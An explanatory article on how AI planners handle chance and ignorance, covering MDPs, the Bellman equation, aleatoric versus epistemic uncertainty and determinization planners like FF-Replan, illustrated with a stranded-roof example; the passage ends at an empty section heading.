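# Ignorance and chance in AI planning

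## What a planner assumes about its world

Automated planning is the part of artificial intelligence that deals with working out a course of action before carrying it out. A planner chooses actions by using a model to predict their results. Examples include the route finder in a car and the software that schedules observations for the Hubble Space Telescope. A planner's predictions can be wrong because the world is partly random and because the planner lacks information about it. Planning methods differ a great deal in how they represent chance and ignorance, and some of the most widely used methods represent neither.

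### States, models, plans and policies

A state is a description of the world at one moment. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011), a survey of the field, uses the example of an office robot that fetches coffee, delivers mail and tidies a lab. A state of the robot's world records where the robot is (five places), how tidy the lab is (five grades) and the answers to four yes-or-no questions, such as whether mail is waiting and whether the robot has coffee. That makes 5 × 5 × 2⁴ = 400 states. An action, such as moving one room clockwise or picking up the mail, takes the world from one state to another. The model is the planner's description of how actions change the world.

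A planner also needs an objective. This can be a goal, which is a condition that the final state must meet, such as the mail being on the user's desk. It can also be a reward, a number attached to each step (negative for using resources or causing damage), whose total the planner tries to maximize. A goal only sorts outcomes into successes and failures, while rewards can also rank the failures, which matters once the planner can no longer rule out failure.

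A planner produces either a plan, which in the strict sense is a fixed list of actions, or a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every situation the planner may be in. A printed list of turns from the station to the library is a plan, and it becomes useless after one wrong turn. A navigation app that gives the next turn from wherever the car is follows a policy.

### The four assumptions of classical planning

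Classical planning is the oldest form of the subject and still the usual starting point. It rests on four simplifying assumptions, all of them false of most real settings:

- Atomic time: each action happens in one indivisible step, and no two actions overlap. Where this is false, the world can change while an action is still under way.
- Deterministic effects: the same action in the same state always has the same result. Where this is false, an action has several possible results and the planner cannot tell beforehand which one it will get.
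- Omniscience: the planner knows the starting state completely and knows exactly what its actions do. This can fail in two separate ways. The state may be hidden, so that the planner does not know where it is starting from, or the rules may be unknown, so that it does not know what its actions will do.
- Sole cause of change: nothing happens except what the planner does. Where this is false, other people, other machines and the weather act too, and a plan can go out of date halfway through.

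Even atomic time, which looks like the most harmless of these assumptions, leaves out effects that occur only when events happen together. Boutilier and colleagues give the example of a table with a glass of water on it. The water spills if a robot lifts one side or something else lifts the other, but if both lift together, the table stays level and the glass stays full. A planner could not predict this by treating the two lifts as separate events, in either order.

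Together, these assumptions mean that the planner never needs to observe its world. Boutilier and colleagues explain that if an agent knows the initial state, the effects of its actions and any outside events, it can work out the exact result of any plan in advance, so observations along the way would add nothing. A fixed sequence of actions is then as good as any plan that includes checks. The office robot can go to the mailroom, pick up the mail, go to the office and hand it over without consulting a sensor.

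But the same sequence makes no provision for surprises. If the mail has not arrived, the robot still performs the pickup action and then travels to the office with nothing to deliver. The textbook chapter *Planning with Uncertainty* concludes more generally that an agent that is not omniscient has to plan to react, because its later actions should depend on what it observes before taking them.

### Markov decision processes

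The standard model for a world with chance in it is the Markov decision process (MDP), which Boutilier and colleagues credit to Richard Bellman's 1957 work. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a table of probabilities and a table of rewards. The probability p(s′|s,a) is the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. For each s and a, these probabilities add up to 1 over all possible next states, including s itself. The reward r(s,a) is the average immediate payoff from taking action a in state s. The planner is given both tables and sees the current state before each choice.

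The Markov assumption is that the present state contains everything relevant to predicting the next one, so earlier history doesn't improve the prediction. A designer can satisfy this assumption even when history matters by including the relevant history in the state. For example, if it matters how long the mail has been in the mailroom, the designer can add that length of time to the state, though this increases the number of states.

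An MDP can model much of what classical planning leaves out. The survey's robot might succeed in moving to the next room 90% of the time and stay where it was the other 10%, which breaks the assumption that actions have deterministic effects. Mail might arrive with probability 0.2 at every step, whatever the robot does, which breaks the assumption that the robot is the only cause of change. The MDP includes both in the probabilities of the next state.

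Omniscience is another matter. A planner working with an MDP cannot predict which result it will get, but it still knows the exact odds, and it always sees where it has ended up. (Models with hidden states exist, and they need further machinery.)

Because the next state is uncertain, a fixed list of actions is no longer enough. *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018), an introductory blog post, describes how a planner usually runs in this setting. The planner observes the current state, outputs a single action, observes the resulting state, and repeats.

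### Expected value, and a person on a roof

A planner in a random world has to compare gambles, usually by their expected value. To calculate it, the planner multiplies the payoff of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability, then adds up the products. If the planner faced the same choice many times, the expected value would be its average payoff.

For example, someone has climbed onto a roof and the ladder has fallen down. Many people are nearby, and one of them will certainly put the ladder back up if the person calls for help. The person could instead climb down without it, with a 40% chance of a fatal fall.

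The story is the "climber" problem from *Probabilistic planning vs replanning* (Little and Thiébaux, 2007). Thiébaux and Little also wrote it as a problem file for the 2008 planning competition. The comment at the top of that file gives the risk as 50-50, but the code, which is what a planner reads, has 0.4. Their version has only a goal, which is to be on the ground and alive. The following payoffs are added for illustration: 0 for climbing down safely, −10 for a fall, and −1 for calling, which means a wait and some embarrassment.

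The two expected values are then:

Climbing alone: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × (−10) = −4

Calling for help: 1 × (−1) = −1

So the planner should call. Climbing would be better only if the risk of falling were below 10%, at which the two options are worth the same.

Considering only the goal gives the same answer here, because calling always succeeds and climbing succeeds 60% of the time. But the two criteria give different answers when the fall risk is 5%. Climbing then has an expected value of −0.5, which beats calling, but a planner that maximizes its chance of reaching the goal would still call. It would do so even at a risk of one in a million, however much trouble the call caused. *Planning with Uncertainty* gives the everyday example of someone who cares only about minimizing the chance of being injured in a car accident. That person would avoid cars, sidewalks and the ground floors of buildings.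 Payoffs let the planner weigh a small risk against the trouble of avoiding it.

These numbers also depend heavily on the judgment of the person who chooses them. A broken neck is arguably much worse than ten times the bother of shouting for help. If the fall counts as −1,000 rather than −10, the break-even risk drops from 10% to 0.1%. Calculating expected value can't determine which number is right.

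### The Bellman equation

Most problems take more than one step, and the worth of an action then includes the worth of the position in which it leaves the planner. For an MDP, the Bellman equation puts this as follows:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

V(s), the value of state s, is the expected total reward from s onwards, with later rewards discounted, if the planner acts as well as possible. Inside the brackets, r(s,a) is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s. The sum Σ gives the expected value of the next state by multiplying the value V(s′) of each possible next state s′ by p(s′|s,a), the probability of reaching it, and adding the results.

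The discount factor γ (gamma), a number at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. At 0, the planner ignores later rewards. γ can be read as the probability that the agent survives to take another step. In practice, it keeps the total finite when the process could go on forever. The term "max over a" selects the action that makes the bracket largest. A policy that takes this action in every state is optimal.

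On the roof, calling for help gets the ladder back up, but the person must still climb down it. That descent is safe and has reward 0, so the state "on the roof, ladder up" has value 0. In the state "on the roof, ladder down", calling is worth −1 + γ × 0 = −1. Climbing down without the ladder is worth −4, with no further rewards. The value of being stranded is the larger of the two, −1.

The equation defines V in terms of itself. One way to solve it is value iteration, which starts with any guess at the values, puts that guess into the right-hand side, uses the result as the next guess, and repeats until the values barely change. *Decision Processes*, a section of the same textbook chapter, works through an example in which Sam decides each weekend whether to party or relax.

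| State | Action | Reward | Chance of being healthy next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Relax | 7 | 0.95 |
| Healthy | Party | 10 | 0.7 |
| Sick | Relax | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sick | Party | 2 | 0.1 |

Sam enjoys a party more than a quiet weekend, whether healthy or sick. If the first guess is 0 for both states, the first round returns the best immediate reward, which is 10 when healthy and 2 when sick, both from partying. The second round adds the discounted values from the first, with γ = 0.8. For a sick Sam, partying is now worth 2 + 0.8 × (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2) = 4.24, while relaxing is worth 0 + 0.8 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2) = 4.8. Relaxing is now better because it gives Sam a higher chance of being healthy next time. After 1,000 rounds the values are 35.71 for healthy and 23.81 for sick, and the optimal policy is to party when healthy and relax when sick.

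### Why designers simplify anyway

With two states this is quick, but each round of value iteration goes through every state, every action and every possible next state, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of features in the description. Twenty more yes-or-no features would take the office robot from 400 states to about 419 million. The number of policies grows even faster. *Decision Processes* gives the example of a robot on a 10 × 10 grid with four possible moves, which has 4¹⁰⁰, or roughly 10⁶⁰, policies. Value iteration does not have to try each policy, but it needs a value for each state, and for large problems the table of values alone can exhaust a computer's memory.

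The classical assumptions remove most of this work. With deterministic effects, one next state has probability 1 and all the others have probability 0, so the sum in the Bellman equation shrinks to a single term:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ V(s′) ]

If every action also has the same cost, the planner has to find the shortest path through a map of states, and there are good algorithms for that. If the starting state is known, the planner needs only one path from there to the goal and can ignore every state that the path does not touch. A ten-step plan then has only one course of events to check, but it would have up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 if each step could turn out in two ways.

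The practical gain is very large. BLACKBOX, a classical planner that Kautz and Selman built in the late 1990s, took six minutes to find a 105-action plan for a logistics problem with 10¹⁶ possible states, too many for any table of values to hold.

This speed is why designers still use classical planners for worlds they know to be random. *POrTAL* (2025), a planner for uncertain settings, uses determinization, which replaces each random action with actions whose outcomes are certain. It then calls a classical planner to do the search.

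## Chance and ignorance as two kinds of uncertainty

In the MDP for the roof, the 40% risk of a fall is one entry in a table, and the planner takes it as given. But the same 40% can describe different situations. The descent may be slippery in a way that nobody can predict, or the person may not know what condition the drainpipe is in.

Chance, or aleatoric uncertainty (from the Latin for dice), is the variation in outcomes that remains even for a planner that knows the model completely. Ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty (from the Greek for knowledge), comes from what the planner does not know but could in principle learn. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure about both. They can look up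 the word, which means head, but they cannot look up how the coin will land.

Both kinds can affect a single action. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that accelerates with a fixed force. It won't reach exactly the same speed every time, which is chance. If the engineers know only that the car weighs between 950 and 1,050 kg, that is ignorance, and they can reduce it by weighing the car more accurately. In an MDP, the probabilities represent chance, and ignorance is doubt about what those probabilities are.

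### Two drainpipes with the same risk

Consider two versions of the drainpipe that the person on the roof would climb down. The first is slippery, and every descent has a 40% risk of a fall, whatever happened on earlier descents. The second is either sound, in which case nobody falls, or loose, in which case 80% of descents end in a fall. The person cannot tell which and gives the two possibilities even odds, so the risk on the first descent of this pipe is also 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, or 40%.

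For a single descent, the best decision is the same for both pipes, because climbing has an expected value of −4 on either and calling for help is still worth −1. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that Bayesians, who express all uncertainty as probabilities, often use this argument against separating the two kinds. If an agent has to choose now, the source of its uncertainty may well be irrelevant. But agents can often wait, refuse to choose or gather information first, and then the source matters.

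The difference appears once someone has climbed down safely. A descent is always safe on a sound pipe and has a 20% chance of being safe on a loose one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the pipe is loose after one safe descent is (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/6, so the risk on the next descent is 0.8 × 1/6, or about 13%.

| Descents so far | Next risk, slippery pipe | Probability that the other pipe is loose | Next risk, sound-or-loose pipe |
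|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| One, safe | 40% | 17% | 13% |
| Two, both safe | 40% | 4% | 3% |
| One, a fall | 40% | 100% | 80% |

With the payoffs used so far, climbing is worth taking only below a 10% risk. After one safe descent of the sound-or-loose pipe, the planner should still call for help, and after two it should climb. On the slippery pipe it should call every time. (It might also pay to test the doubtful pipe before climbing, which would be pointless on the slippery one.)

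These figures hold only if the pipe's condition doesn't change. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that an observer can estimate a coin's bias from repeated tosses, but not if somebody may swap the coin between tosses. Likewise, if each descent pulls the brackets a little further out of the wall, two safe descents are much weaker evidence about the third.

### Why shared ignorance makes failures happen together

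Now suppose 100 people climb down the same pipe, and none of them finds out what happened to the others. On average there are 40 falls, whichever pipe it is. On the slippery pipe, the standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the average, is √(100 × 0.4 × 0.6), or about 5. So the number of falls will usually be between 30 and 50.

On the pipe that may be sound or loose, the number of people who fall will almost never be in that range, because either nobody falls or about 80 people do. Chance contributes 8 to the variance (the average of 0 for a sound pipe and 16 for a loose one), and not knowing whether the pipe is sound or loose contributes 1,600. The total of 1,608 gives a standard deviation of about 40.

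With 10,000 descents of the slippery pipe, the proportion of falls would typically be within half a percentage point of 40%, but on the sound-or-loose pipe it would still be either 0% or about 80%. Rigter (2022) points out in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that when outcomes vary by chance, a planner that will run the same policy many times can reasonably consider only expected value, because the good and bad runs average out. Runs that share an unknown fact do not average out in this way.

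Backups are also less reliable when the same unknown affects all of them. The probability that ten descents all end in falls is 0.4¹⁰ on the slippery pipe, about 1 in 10,000, and 0.5 × 0.8¹⁰ on the other pipe, about 1 in 19. An engineer who treated descents on the other pipe as independent would underestimate this risk by a factor of 512. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) warns structural engineers that ignorance can make random events depend on one another, and that an analyst who mistakes ignorance for chance may overlook the dependence.

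The same arithmetic applies to many copies of one automated system. An operator might have 1,000 delivery robots that run the same software, each with a 1% risk of failing on the first icy day. If the failures are independent, the operator can expect about 10, give or take 3, and can size a repair crew accordingly. If the 1% is instead the probability that the shared software has a wrong model of ice, the average is still 10, but there will most likely be no failures, with a 1% chance that all 1,000 robots fail on the same morning.

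The standard deviation is larger here because the unknown fact is the same for all 100 people. If each person had a separate pipe, and each pipe were sound or loose independently of the others, the standard deviation would go back to about 5, although each person would be just as ignorant as before.

### Measuring the two parts in bits

The most widely used way to split uncertainty into chance and ignorance relies on entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an outcome is. For outcomes with probabilities p, the entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. The decomposition is:

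H(Y) = E[ H(Y|θ) ] + I(Y; θ)

Y is the outcome, and θ (theta) is the true model, here "sound" or "loose". H(Y) is the total uncertainty. The chance part, E[H(Y|θ)], is the entropy that would remain if the planner knew the true model, averaged over the models it considers possible. The ignorance part, I(Y; θ), is the remainder. It is the mutual information between the outcome and the model, which measures how much the planner would learn, on average, about which model is true from seeing one outcome.

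For the sound-or-loose pipe, a 40% risk gives a total of 0.97 bits. A sound pipe has an entropy of 0 and a loose one, with its 80% risk, has 0.72, so the average is 0.36. That leaves 0.61:

0.97 = 0.36 + 0.61

For the slippery pipe, there is only one model to consider, so all 0.97 bits are chance.

The calculation needs a probability for each possible model. Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, do this in general by treating the environment itself as a random quantity, such as a set of coins with unknown biases, even though there is really only one environment. The probabilities then describe the designer's ignorance. (Whether the designer has any grounds for choosing them, such as the even odds for the pipe, is a separate problem.)

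A neural network doesn't come with a list of possible models and their odds, so engineers often train an ensemble, which is several networks that learn the same task from different random starting points. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to split an ensemble's uncertainty into chance and ignorance. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the networks' averaged prediction. The chance part is the average of the entropies of the networks' separate predictions. The ignorance part is the total minus the chance part.

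For example, if one network predicts a 0% risk of falling and another predicts 80%, the method gives 0.61 bits of ignorance, the same as for the pipe. If both predict 40%, it gives none. The method measures ignorance by how much the networks disagree, so it cannot detect a mistake they all share.

### Cases that are hard to classify

Someone tosses a fair coin and covers it before anyone can look. Before the toss, the uncertainty about the result is chance. Once the coin has landed, the uncertainty is ignorance, because lifting the hand would reveal the result. The probability of heads is one half in both cases, and a bet on heads is worth the same.

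It is debatable whether even the uncertainty before the toss is chance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman say it is, except for Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that could predict how the coin lands because it knows the position and motion of every particle. Badings and colleagues avoid this problem by counting uncertainty as chance when nobody could realistically gather the missing knowledge, though they admit that what is "realistic" may be a matter of philosophical debate.

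A pseudo-random number generator, a program that computes a series of numbers by a fixed rule from a starting number called the seed, is a similar case. Its output looks like dice rolls to anyone without the seed, but is entirely predictable to anyone who has both the program and the seed. A planner that has no way to find the seed can usually treat the numbers as chance without planning any worse. But suppose two robots meet in a corridor and each uses such a generator to decide which way to dodge. If they have the same seed, they will choose alike every time, and a designer who modeled their choices as independent coin tosses will be badly wrong about how often they get stuck.

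In practice, risk analysts can struggle to separate chance from ignorance. In a safety study by PNNL, a US national laboratory, the physical model and almost all of its inputs were deterministic, which made it hard to say which uncertainties to label as chance. PNNL mentions the view that this ambiguity is unimportant if it doesn't affect the decision, and it set out to check whether relabeling the uncertainties changed the study's conclusions.

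The hardest case is a variable that the designer left out of the model. Suppose that everyone who tries the slippery pipe when it is wet falls, nobody who tries it dry does, and it is wet on four days out of ten. A planner whose states don't include the weather will find a 40% risk, which is chance within its model and won't change even after thousands of recorded descents. If the designer adds a yes-or-no feature for rain, the risk on any given day becomes either 0% or 100%.

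*Distinguishing and integrating aleatoric and epistemic variation in uncertainty quantification* (2011) classes omissions from a model as ignorance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe an example in classification, where two groups that overlap on one measurement can separate completely once the designer adds a second. But a model with more features takes more data to fit, so adding features tends to reduce chance and increase ignorance.

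### A split that depends on the model

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen accept that labeling an uncertainty epistemic (ignorance) or aleatory (chance) is a judgment by the modeler. They call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeler sees a possible way to reduce it, by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory if not. Hüllermeier and Waegeman agree that the same uncertainty can be chance in one model and ignorance in another.

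The amount of epistemic uncertainty depends on which models analysts select, and some analysts see this as a reason to drop the distinction between chance and ignorance. In a review of earthquake-hazard methods, the US National Academies call this dependence undesirable and ask whether a hazard study needs the distinction at all. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen defend the distinction on practical grounds, because it helps modelers see which uncertainties they could reduce with more work.

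The drainpipes support the practical answer, I think it is fair to say, because the choice of model has consequences that anyone can check.

If the risk drops after a safe descent, or if falls come in clusters, the sound-or-loose model was the better one. The split between chance and ignorance depends on the model, but some models are still better than others. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) adds a third kind of uncertainty, about whether the model's variables and categories are adequate, which neither term of the entropy formula measures.

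### Criticism of the decomposition, and replies

Critics in machine learning object less to the distinction than to how researchers measure the two kinds of uncertainty. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that researchers use these two words for too many concepts. "Aleatoric" can refer to the noise in the training data, the noise in the test data or the average entropy in the formula, though these can all differ. Researchers also treat the formula's two terms as the uncertainty that unlimited data would leave and the uncertainty it would remove. The paper shows that the terms are only estimates of those quantities, and sometimes poor ones.

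In the sound-or-loose pipe example, unlimited experience would leave 0.72 bits of uncertainty about each descent if the pipe is loose and none if it is sound. The formula's 0.36 is the average of the two and is wrong in both cases. A single fall raises the "chance" part from 0.36 to 0.72, although the pipe hasn't changed. This is a favorable case, because one of the planner's two hypotheses is true. Bickford Smith and colleagues found large errors even in very simple experiments where the model was sure to converge on the truth eventually, and the errors shrank only as data accumulated.

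They propose to start from the decision instead. The uncertainty in a set of beliefs is then the loss an agent expects when it acts as well as those beliefs allow. If the loss is the squared error of a numerical guess, this uncertainty is the variance. For one standard way of scoring probabilities, it is the entropy. The reducible part is how much the expected loss would fall with more data, given a particular way of collecting the data and learning from it. In the roof example, this would measure uncertainty in payoffs rather than bits.

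Another complaint is that mutual information, the ignorance term, is not at its highest under complete ignorance, an earlier finding that *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) repeats. If a pipe's fall risk could be anything from 0% to 100%, with every value equally likely, the formula gives 0.28 bits of ignorance. If the pipe is instead either perfectly safe or certain to fail, with even odds, the formula gives 1 bit, though the planner arguably knows more about that pipe. A single descent would show whether the second pipe is safe, so mutual information makes more sense as a measure of what one descent would teach than as a measure of how little the planner knows.

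The paper uses variance instead. For the sound-or-loose pipe, the total variance of a single descent is 0.24, with 0.08 from chance and 0.16 from ignorance. The ignorance share, two thirds, is also the correlation between falls on any two descents of the same pipe, so this split directly measures how strongly failures cluster. The paper holds that variance avoids the faults of mutual information, but Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that variance isn't highest for an even spread of possibilities either.

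Ensembles can also give misleading estimates of ignorance. Christensen and colleagues trained image classifiers of four sizes, from 4 million to 41 million parameters, and left three classes of image out of the training data. The chance estimate was often better than the ignorance estimate at flagging images from the missing classes, although the ignorance estimate should be better at this. As the networks grew, ignorance's share of the total estimated uncertainty fell to about 20%. Earlier studies had found that the ignorance estimate can shrink as networks grow even when training data are scarce, so a low estimate is poor evidence that a large model has learned its subject.

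Part of the cause is arithmetic. Suppose that nine out of ten networks are certain that an image shows a cat, and the tenth gives a 10% probability to a dog. The total uncertainty is 0.08 bits, which the recipe splits into 0.05 for chance and only 0.03 for ignorance, although the only doubt comes from one network that disagrees with the rest. Christensen and colleagues prove that, with two classes, this is the largest ignorance part that ten predictions with the same total can give. Larger ensembles ease this limit but need more computation.

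The replies defend the distinction better than they defend the entropy formula. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) derives both parts from a single measure of expected loss and adds a term for the model's bias, which makes the comparison with reality part of the decomposition. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) supports the distinction with experiments. The ignorance estimate was higher for wrong predictions than for right ones, while the chance estimate was nearly the same for both and varied with the ambiguity of the input. However, that system learns its chance estimate separately and takes its ignorance estimate from the variance of an ensemble, so its success is little evidence about systems that calculate both from the same entropies.

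In response to this criticism, *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of software that reads facial expressions, checks its estimates of chance and ignorance against outside evidence. Both estimates tend to rise when an image is corrupted, so theory alone can't establish that they measure different things. The study compares the chance estimate with how much human labelers disagree about a face, and the ignorance estimate with how far the images differ from the training data.

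## Planners that treat luck as something they can choose

On the slippery drainpipe, 40% of descents end in a fall, and the climber can't control which ones. A planner can have this figure in its model and still act as if it could choose how each descent ends. Three popular methods make this mistake in different ways. Determinization replaces actions that have random outcomes with actions that have certain ones. Planning as inference assumes success and works backwards to the actions. Return-conditioned models learn from recorded behavior and imitate whatever came before a good result. The mistake does little harm in many problems, which helps explain why people keep using these methods.

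### How FF-Replan works

The best-known planner of the first kind is FF-Replan. Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007), in *FF-Replan*, published its first technical description, three years after it had won a competition against more elaborate rivals. It works in five steps:

1. Before acting, it converts the model into one without chance.
2. It passes this model to FF, a fast classical planner, which returns a list of actions leading from the current state to the goal.
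3. It works out which states the list should pass through, and stores each state in a table with its planned action.
4. It performs the first action and looks up the resulting state. If the state is in the table, it performs the action stored there, and so on until it reaches the goal.
5. If the state is not in the table, something unexpected has happened, and it goes back to step 2 from the new state.

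Step 1 has two versions. The most-likely version keeps only the most probable outcome of each action. The all-outcomes version turns every outcome into a separate action with a certain result. On the roof, "climb down" becomes two actions, "climb down and arrive safely" and "climb down and fall", and FF can put either one into the plan. When FF-Replan carries out the plan, it translates the chosen action back into "climb down", and the outcome is still random.

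The all-outcomes version does not use the probabilities, so a plan can rely on an outcome with a 1% chance as readily as one with a 99% chance. The most-likely version uses the probabilities only to pick the likeliest outcome of each action.

### The roof without chance

*Probabilistically interesting planning problems* summarizes how Little and Thiébaux tried three such conversions on the roof problem. Their problem has no payoffs, so the planner looks for the shortest plan that reaches the goal. Climbing down alone takes one action, while calling for help takes two because the person must then climb down the ladder.

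| Conversion | Cost of climbing alone | Cost of calling, then using the ladder | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely outcome, each action costs 1 | 1 | 2 | Climb |
| All outcomes, each action costs 1 | 1 | 2 | Climb |
| All outcomes, each costs −ln p | 0.51 | 0 | Call |

A planner that uses either of the first two conversions chooses the climb, which kills the climber 40% of the time. Replanning cannot help after a fatal fall.

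The most-likely version can also change its plan completely when the risk barely changes. The planner would climb if the risk of falling were 49% but call for help if it were 51%, because falling would then be the most likely outcome and climbing would never reach the goal in the simplified model.

The third conversion does better because it gives an outcome with probability p a cost of −ln p, which is zero for a certain outcome and rises as the outcome becomes less likely. The lowest-cost plan is then the single most probable course of events. That isn't always the plan most likely to succeed, because a plan's chance of success may be spread over many outcomes. Suppose that ten neighbors can hear the call and exactly one, chosen at random, will bring the ladder. If the model lists these as ten outcomes with probability 0.1 each, each one costs −ln 0.1, or 2.3. Climbing still costs 0.51,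 so the planner chooses to climb, although the call is as certain to work as before.

### Results in two competitions

FF-Replan won the first international probabilistic planning competition, in 2004. A server simulated the world and drew each action's outcome at random. Each planner had 15 minutes to make 30 attempts at each problem. Most of the entrants solved MDPs, and they lost to the version of FF-Replan that assumes each action will have its most likely outcome.

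Fourteen of the 20 problems that Yoon and colleagues report involved stacking blocks or delivering boxes. The most-likely version reached the goal in all 30 attempts on 12 of these. The all-outcomes version, which they tested later, did so on all 14. Mistakes in these problems are easy to undo. If a block falls onto the table or a truck ends up in the wrong city, the planner makes a new plan from there.

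Three of the other problems contained dead ends, which are states from which the goal can no longer be reached. The results, in successful attempts out of 30, were much worse:

| Problem | Danger | Most-likely version | All-outcomes version | Best other planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploding blocks | Putting a block down may destroy what is under it | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Flat tires | One of two routes has no spare tires | 7 | 7 | 30 |
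| Tower of Hanoi | Moving two disks at once may ruin the puzzle | 0 | 11 | 17 |

The most-likely version failed because it had deleted the disasters from its model. They were still present in the all-outcomes version, but only as actions that no sensible plan would include. (The exploding blocks defeated the planners that did reason about probabilities as well, so representing chance is not enough if the planner can't finish the calculation.)

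Optimism can also help, as it did on a travel problem from the same competition. Each trip ends with an action that usually fails, so the planner has to repeat it until it works. The most-likely version planned as if the action never works, found no plan, and failed all 30 attempts. The all-outcomes version planned as if the action would work, tried it, replanned when it failed, and succeeded in all 30.

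FF-Replan was not among the four entrants listed in the official report on the 2006 competition (Bonet and Givan, 2006), but Yoon and colleagues ran it on the same 135 problems. Averaged over the nine types of problem, the all-outcomes version succeeded in 77% of attempts, against 54% for the official winner and 41% for the most-likely version. The all-outcomes version was the best planner on five of the nine types.

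Three of those five types contained dead ends, which seemed to contradict the diagnosis, so Yoon and colleagues investigated. They found that the exploding-block problems of 2006 were much easier than those of 2004 because the explosions mattered less. Many of the tire problems needed no careful choice of route, and FF-Replan seemed to have been lucky on those that did. Yoon and colleagues concluded that the competitions had not tested the full difficulty of planning under chance, and suggested that future organizers use a replanner to find problems on which it does badly.

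### Problems in which the odds matter

Little and Thiébaux defined the problems on which a determinizing planner loses something important, and called them "probabilistically interesting". Such a problem meets three conditions:

- More than one path leads from the start to the goal.
- Where the paths divide, the planner's choice of action affects which one it follows. If luck alone decides, a better planner can't do any better.
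- There is a dead end that the planner can avoid, but not trivially. At some state on the way to the goal, two actions both leave a chance of success, and one of them has a higher probability of leading to the dead end.

The last condition excludes several kinds of problem that look dangerous. Stacking blocks has no dead ends. If every action carries the same risk of disaster, the choice between them makes no difference. If an action leads only to disaster, any planner seeking the goal will leave it out. The roof meets all three conditions with just two options.

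These conditions are about the chance of reaching the goal, but a determinizing planner can also waste a lot of effort without ever failing. *POrTAL* describes a robot looking for a cup that is probably on the desk but may be on the kitchen table. The best plan is to check the table on the way to the desk. FF-Replan doesn't consider several possibilities at once, so it will usually go to the desk first and come back if the cup isn't there. In the 2006 blocks problems, a rival planner that solved every problem needed only about half as many actions as FF-Replan. Pineda and Zilberstein (2019), in *Probabilistic Planning with Reduced Models*, note that a determinized plan can be arbitrarily worse than the best plan.

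### What hindsight repairs

One fix, hindsight optimization, keeps the fast classical planner but stops it from choosing outcomes. Before planning, the method uses the true probabilities to sample how every action in every state would turn out at each future step. Nothing in this sampled future is left to chance, so a classical planner can find the best plan for it. The method repeats this for many sampled futures, averages the results for each action it could take now, and chooses the action with the best average.

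On the roof, this correctly favors calling for help. Climbing ends in a fall in about 40% of the sampled futures, so it averages about −4 with the payoffs used so far, while calling for help is worth −1.

What remains is that the planner knows the future when it chooses its later actions. With F for a sampled future and π for a policy, the true value of a state and its hindsight value are:

True value: max over π of E_F[ total reward of π in F ]

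Hindsight value: E_F[ max over π of total reward of π in F ]

The true value comes from a single policy that must handle every future, while the hindsight value uses a separate plan tailored to each one. The hindsight value is therefore never lower than the true value, and it can be much higher.

Suppose the person on the roof can also step across to a ledge at the back. Nobody can hear calls from there, and there is no way back to the roof. Three slippery pipes lead down from the ledge, each with an independent 40% risk of failing. The true value of going to the ledge is −4, because the person will have to pick a pipe without knowing which ones will hold. But each sampled future specifies which pipes hold, so the planner picks one that does if there is one. All three fail in only 0.4³, or 6.4%, of futures, so the hindsight value of going to the ledge is −0.64. This is better than −1, so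 the planner chooses the ledge. Once the person is there, the planner correctly calculates that every pipe is worth −4. Adding more such pipes would raise the ledge's hindsight value further without making it any safer.

The method is also slow, because the computation it needs grows with the number of actions times the number of futures. In *Improving Determinization in Hindsight for Online Probabilistic Planning*, Yoon, Ruml and colleagues describe a faster version that finds the best plan for each sampled future and then evaluates only the first actions of those plans. They point out that this can bring back the original mistake. In their example, one action is certain to reach the goal in two steps, while several others each have a 0.5 probability of reaching it in one step and otherwise lead to a dead end. In any sampled future, at least one of the risky actions will probably work, and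 it will be quicker than the safe one. With ten risky actions, the safe action begins the best plan in only 1 future in 1,024, so a planner that samples 30 futures has a 97% chance of never evaluating it.

A simpler repair is policy rollout. For each action, the planner simulates taking it and then following FF-Replan, with the simulator drawing each outcome at random as the action is taken. The action's value is the average result over many simulations. Because the simulated FF-Replan has no access to future outcomes, it falls from the ledge 40% of the time, and the ledge gets its true value of −4. Yoon and colleagues found that policy rollout significantly improved on plain FF-Replan in the 2006 exploding blocks problems.

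Pineda and Zilberstein instead put some of the chance back into the model. They divide the outcomes of each action into primary ones, which can happen any number of times, and exceptions, which the planner assumes will happen at most k times. With k = 0 and one primary outcome per action, this is the most-likely version of FF-Replan. With k = 1, the planner uses the full probabilities until the first exception happens. That is enough for the roof example, because a fall is a single exception, so the planner accounts for its 40% risk. RFF, a planner built by Teichteil-Königsbuch, Infantes and Kuter, keeps determinization but runs simulations to estimate how likely its plan is to fail, and extends the plan until that probability is below a set limit.

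### Assuming success and inferring the actions

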